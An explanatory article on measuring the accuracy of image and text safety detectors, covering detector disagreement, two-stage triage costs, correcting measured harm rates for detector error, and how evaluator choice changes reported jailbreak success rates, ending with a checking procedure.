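Additional detectors flag more images, but detectors often disagree. *MONET* (2026) describes a large open image collection that its developers filtered with several NSFW classifiers. *No Safe Dose* (2026) rechecked 1.5 million real photographs from that collection. None had a score above 0.5 in MONET's own data, presumably because the developers had removed such pictures. Four other detectors together flagged 91,466 of the photographs, or 6.1%. Llama Guard 3 flagged 3.4%, while LlavaGuard, ShieldGemma and the Stable Diffusion filter each flagged about 1%.

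Those four shares add up to 6.6%, barely more than the 6.1% of photographs flagged by at least one detector, so the detectors rarely flagged the same photograph. Only one detector flagged more than nine in ten of the flagged photographs, so a developer who deletes everything that any detector flags would mostly delete photographs that the other three did not flag. Without human labels, it is unclear how many of the flagged photographs were harmful.

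### Triage before a costlier judge

In triage, the scorer checks everything and passes on only what it flags. For example, a platform might receive a million pictures, 1% of them harmful, and use a scorer with 95% recall and a 10% false positive rate.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on to the judge | 9,500 | 99,000 | 108,500 |
| Cleared by the screen | 500 | 891,000 | 891,500 |

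The judge's workload falls by 89%. At the $20 per 1,000 pictures that GPT-4V cost in the UnsafeBench tests, the bill would fall from $20,000 to $2,170. However, 500 harmful pictures never reach the judge, so even a perfect judge would miss them. If the judge catches 90% of the harmful pictures it receives, the whole system catches 8,550 of the 10,000.

If a lower threshold raised the screen's recall to 99% and its false positive rate to 30%, the screen would miss only 100 harmful pictures, but the judge would have to check 306,900 pictures. That is about 500 extra checks for each additional harmful picture that reaches the judge.

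TikTok uses triage in production, as *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes. When a harmful trend appears, moderators or a clustering program pick example videos, and the screen looks for new uploads with similar embeddings. In a check of three trends with 486 videos in total, it found 96% to 100% of the videos in each trend, while the platform's ordinary classifier found at most about 2%. The paper doesn't explain how the reviewers identified all the videos in each trend, so the true recall could be lower.

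TikTok's embeddings are not off the shelf either. Liang and colleagues started from CLIP and trained it on 430 million videos, 230 million of which had detailed labels. On four moderation tasks, 69% to 89% of the top 200 matches were relevant, compared with 9% to 56% for a model trained on the same data with CLIP's method, which doesn't use the risk labels. This screen's success is therefore weak evidence for using plain CLIP in the same role.

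*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second stage, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge the remaining videos. The screen filters out 97.5% of the traffic, and the combined system costs 1.5% as much as running the judge on everything. In a live test on 12 kinds of violation, the platform acted on 41% more videos. But the accuracy test used only videos that the screen had passed to the judge, 50,000 in all, so it could not detect harmful videos among the 97.5% filtered out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the screen may miss some.

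An operator can look for such misses by labelling a sample of the pictures the screen clears, but a small random sample won't be enough. In the invented example, only one cleared picture in about 1,800 is harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain no harmful ones. The operator can search more efficiently by sampling heavily just below the threshold, where misses are likely, and weighting the results to represent all the cleared pictures.

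For text, the screen can be even simpler. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes a training-data filter that uses a list of blocked terms to approve about 90% of documents and sends those with two or more of the terms to a small trained classifier.

Adding a more expensive second stage doesn't always improve the result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a language model's training text. They had no labelled documents, so they tested their filters on documents written by AI models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge, did best with an F1 score of 0.96, and a small fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the text, so one version used it as a second step after the small classifier.

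A language model trained on text filtered in both steps did slightly better on questions about such weapons than one trained on unfiltered text. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked better. At the chosen threshold, it lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing would give 25%). Chen and colleagues suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones, which would explain why the wrong filter had scored best on the test.

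### Measuring how safe a generator is

Researchers often report the share of a generator's pictures that a detector flags as if it were the share that are harmful. The two differ whenever the detector makes mistakes. If $t$ is the true share of harmful pictures, $r$ the detector's recall and $f$ its false positive rate, the measured share is

$$m = r\,t + f\,(1-t).$$

Suppose 20% of a generator's pictures are harmful, and the detector has a recall of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.1. The measured share of harmful pictures is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 22%, which is close to the true 20%. The first term is the share of pictures that are harmful and correctly flagged, and the second is the share that are false alarms.

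Suppose a new safety method makes the pictures look more like paintings but removes no harmful content. If the detector's recall on paintings is only 0.4, the measured share of harmful pictures falls to 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 16%, and the method appears to have removed more than a quarter of the harm. This could happen in practice, since the UnsafeBench tests found that an oil-painting style made detectors less accurate.

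If the error rates are known, solving for $t$ gives the true share:

$$t = \frac{m-f}{r-f}.$$

A correction based on outdated error rates can be worse than no correction. With the new recall of 0.4, the correction gives (0.16 − 0.1)/(0.4 − 0.1) = 20%, which is correct. With the old recall of 0.7, it gives 10%, so the useless method appears to have halved the harm.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this formula, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening, to language models used as judges. They also calculate how uncertain the corrected result is when the error rates come from a limited number of human labels. For a judge with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, they find that about 200 labelled examples give a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. The measured share in that example is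 30%, which makes the corrected share zero and cuts off the lower half of the interval. By the same formula, a measured share of 50% would need almost 900 labels for an interval that narrow.

The correction also becomes unstable when $r-f$ is small, because it divides by that difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which a judge graded answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge's $r-f$ was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so no single pair of error rates suited both. The same formula applies when a judge scores harm instead of correctness.

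Comparing two generators, or one generator before and after a safety method is applied, therefore requires labelled pictures from both. Even using separate error rates for each may not be enough if the detector is poor. When Fiedler corrected each model's result with that model's own error rates, the estimated difference was close to zero, but its interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

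### What 400 labelled pictures can show

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* checked detectors against human labels before relying on one. Two people labelled 400 pictures and agreed well with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.786). OpenAI's commercial moderation service matched their labels most often (89.2%, against 73.5% for a CLIP-based probe and 59.0% for the Stable Diffusion filter). The researchers therefore used it to compare two diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures step by step, with five newer multimodal language models that can generate pictures.

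Agreement is useful for choosing a detector, but it doesn't give the recall or false positive rate needed for the formula. An overall figure also can't show whether the detector is equally accurate on all seven generators.

The moderation service gave the diffusion models lower unsafe rates partly because they often failed to understand the prompt. On 50 crude prompts from the internet forum 4chan, 80% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were garbled or just showed text, compared with at most 4.5% for each of the five newer models. The service labelled 99.4% of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe. Those labels may well be right, since a garbled picture is usually harmless, but a generator that can't draw what the user asks for hasn't learned to avoid harm. Reporting the share of damaged pictures next to the unsafe rate would make these failures visible.

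The researchers also repeated their comparison using the CLIP-based probe and concluded that the pattern held. It did on average, but some individual results changed. On one set of detailed prompts, the moderation service rated all five newer models less safe than both diffusion models. The probe rated one of the newer models, Janus, safer than both, with an unsafe rate of 31% compared with 34% and 38%.

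### Guiding and grading with the same detector

Some safety methods use a detector to steer a generator away from harmful pictures. If the same detector then grades the results, any harmful pictures it misses count as safe. Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, avoid this by steering with LAION's probe and grading nudity with NudeNet. On one set of attack prompts, the share of pictures that NudeNet flagged fell from 66.5% to 5.2%. When they steered with NudeNet instead, they graded with LLaVA and GPT-4o and found similar safety.

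Their violence test is less independent. They steered with a small network trained to the same design as LAION's probe, and graded the pictures with Q16. Both detectors appear to run on CLIP embeddings, so they may share CLIP's mistakes.

Han and Lee likewise checked their generator with Q16 after training it against NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. Their method still ranked first, and the order of the competing methods did not change. But Q16 is a better check for violence than for nudity. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses Q16 only for harms other than nudity because Q16's developers did not train it specifically on nudity.

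Detectors can also disagree widely on the same pictures. In *TEA* (2026), NudeNet flagged 67.9% of one generator's pictures and LlavaGuard flagged 11.5%. According to the paper, NudeNet detects body parts, while LlavaGuard doesn't treat exposed skin on a clothed person as unsafe in itself. *CGCE* (2025) adds GPT-4o mini as a second judge for a similar reason.

Even results from the same detector may not be comparable between papers. *Haste Makes Waste?* uses NudeNet's default threshold of 0.2, while Choi and Yoon use 0.6. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses 0.7, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* uses 0.8 to reduce false alarms. *Haste Makes Waste?* also counts exposed buttocks as unsafe, while the paper that uses 0.7 does not.

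The way researchers count flags can reverse a result. Xue and colleagues generated ten pictures per prompt and found that SAeUron, an existing safety method, lowered the share of pictures flagged for the generator FLUX.1 from 24.7% to 21.0% but raised the share of prompts with at least one flagged picture from 54.0% to 57.3%. The per-prompt measure is also very sensitive to false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of harmless pictures, independently of each other, about 40% of harmless prompts would have at least one flag among their ten pictures.

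### How the evaluator changes the result

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that test whether chatbots give harmful answers under attack, and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Most of the others took one from an earlier dataset, classifier or prompt, and 23 gave none.

Eight evaluators then scored the same answers from two older chatbots, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The evaluators were a search for refusal phrases, three classifiers and four versions of GPT-4o as a judge. For one attack, a person also labelled all 1,040 answers and found that the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3. The evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

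Two of them disagreed about whether Llama 2 or Llama 3 was easier to attack. Llama 2 was easier according to the HarmBench classifier (4.4% against 1.9%), and Llama 3 was easier according to OpenAI's moderation service (7.7% against 3.5%). The classifier missed many answers containing fake news or fake reviews. The moderation service flagged refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

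The moderation service's overall figure makes it look more accurate than it was. It flagged 5.6% of all the answers, close to the 4.6% that humans judged harmful, but it caught only 13 of the 48 harmful answers and flagged 45 harmless ones. The two rates were close because the 35 harmful answers it missed nearly offset the 45 harmless ones it flagged.

The success rate also depended on the cut-off used on a judge's 1-to-5 scale. It was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only scores of 5 did. Large differences were more robust, as a second attack had a far higher success rate than the first under all eight evaluators. The human labels came from one person, so Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth. They recommend that researchers define harm explicitly, check the evaluator on a small labelled sample and consider reporting results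 from more than one evaluator.

### A checking procedure

The following steps apply to all three uses.

1. *Label local data.* Take items from the content that the scorer will actually process, and have at least two people label them under the written policy without seeing the scores. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which compares six text embedding models for moderation, warns that the ranking may differ on other data and advises users to repeat the comparison on their own. The number of harmful items matters most for recall. If a scorer catches 18 of 20, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to between 83% and 94%.

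2. *Count misses and false alarms separately.* Do this for each category of harm and each group of people that the content shows or mentions. Where harm is rare, a random sample will contain too few harmful items, so add items from searches or user reports as well as from the scorer's own flags. Otherwise the sample will leave out the kinds of harm that the scorer misses.

3. *Set the threshold on separate data.* Use one part of the labels to choose the threshold and another to measure the errors. A threshold that looks best on a small sample partly fits chance, so its error rates on that sample will usually be too low. It helps to fix the rule in advance, for example that the scorer may flag at most 1% of harmless items.

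4. *Add a second evaluator of a different kind.* A scorer that runs on CLIP needs a check from one that doesn't, and a detector that steered or trained a generator shouldn't be the only one to grade it. People should then look at a sample of the items on which the two disagree, and at some on which they agree, since both can make the same mistake.

5. *Check again when the data change.* A new generator, safety method, policy or model version can change the error rates, and so can a new trend among users. TikTok's system keeps measuring the precision of its matches and adjusts the stored examples and thresholds as it falls. Precision can't reveal missed videos, however, so an operator also needs fresh labels from the content that the scorer has cleared.
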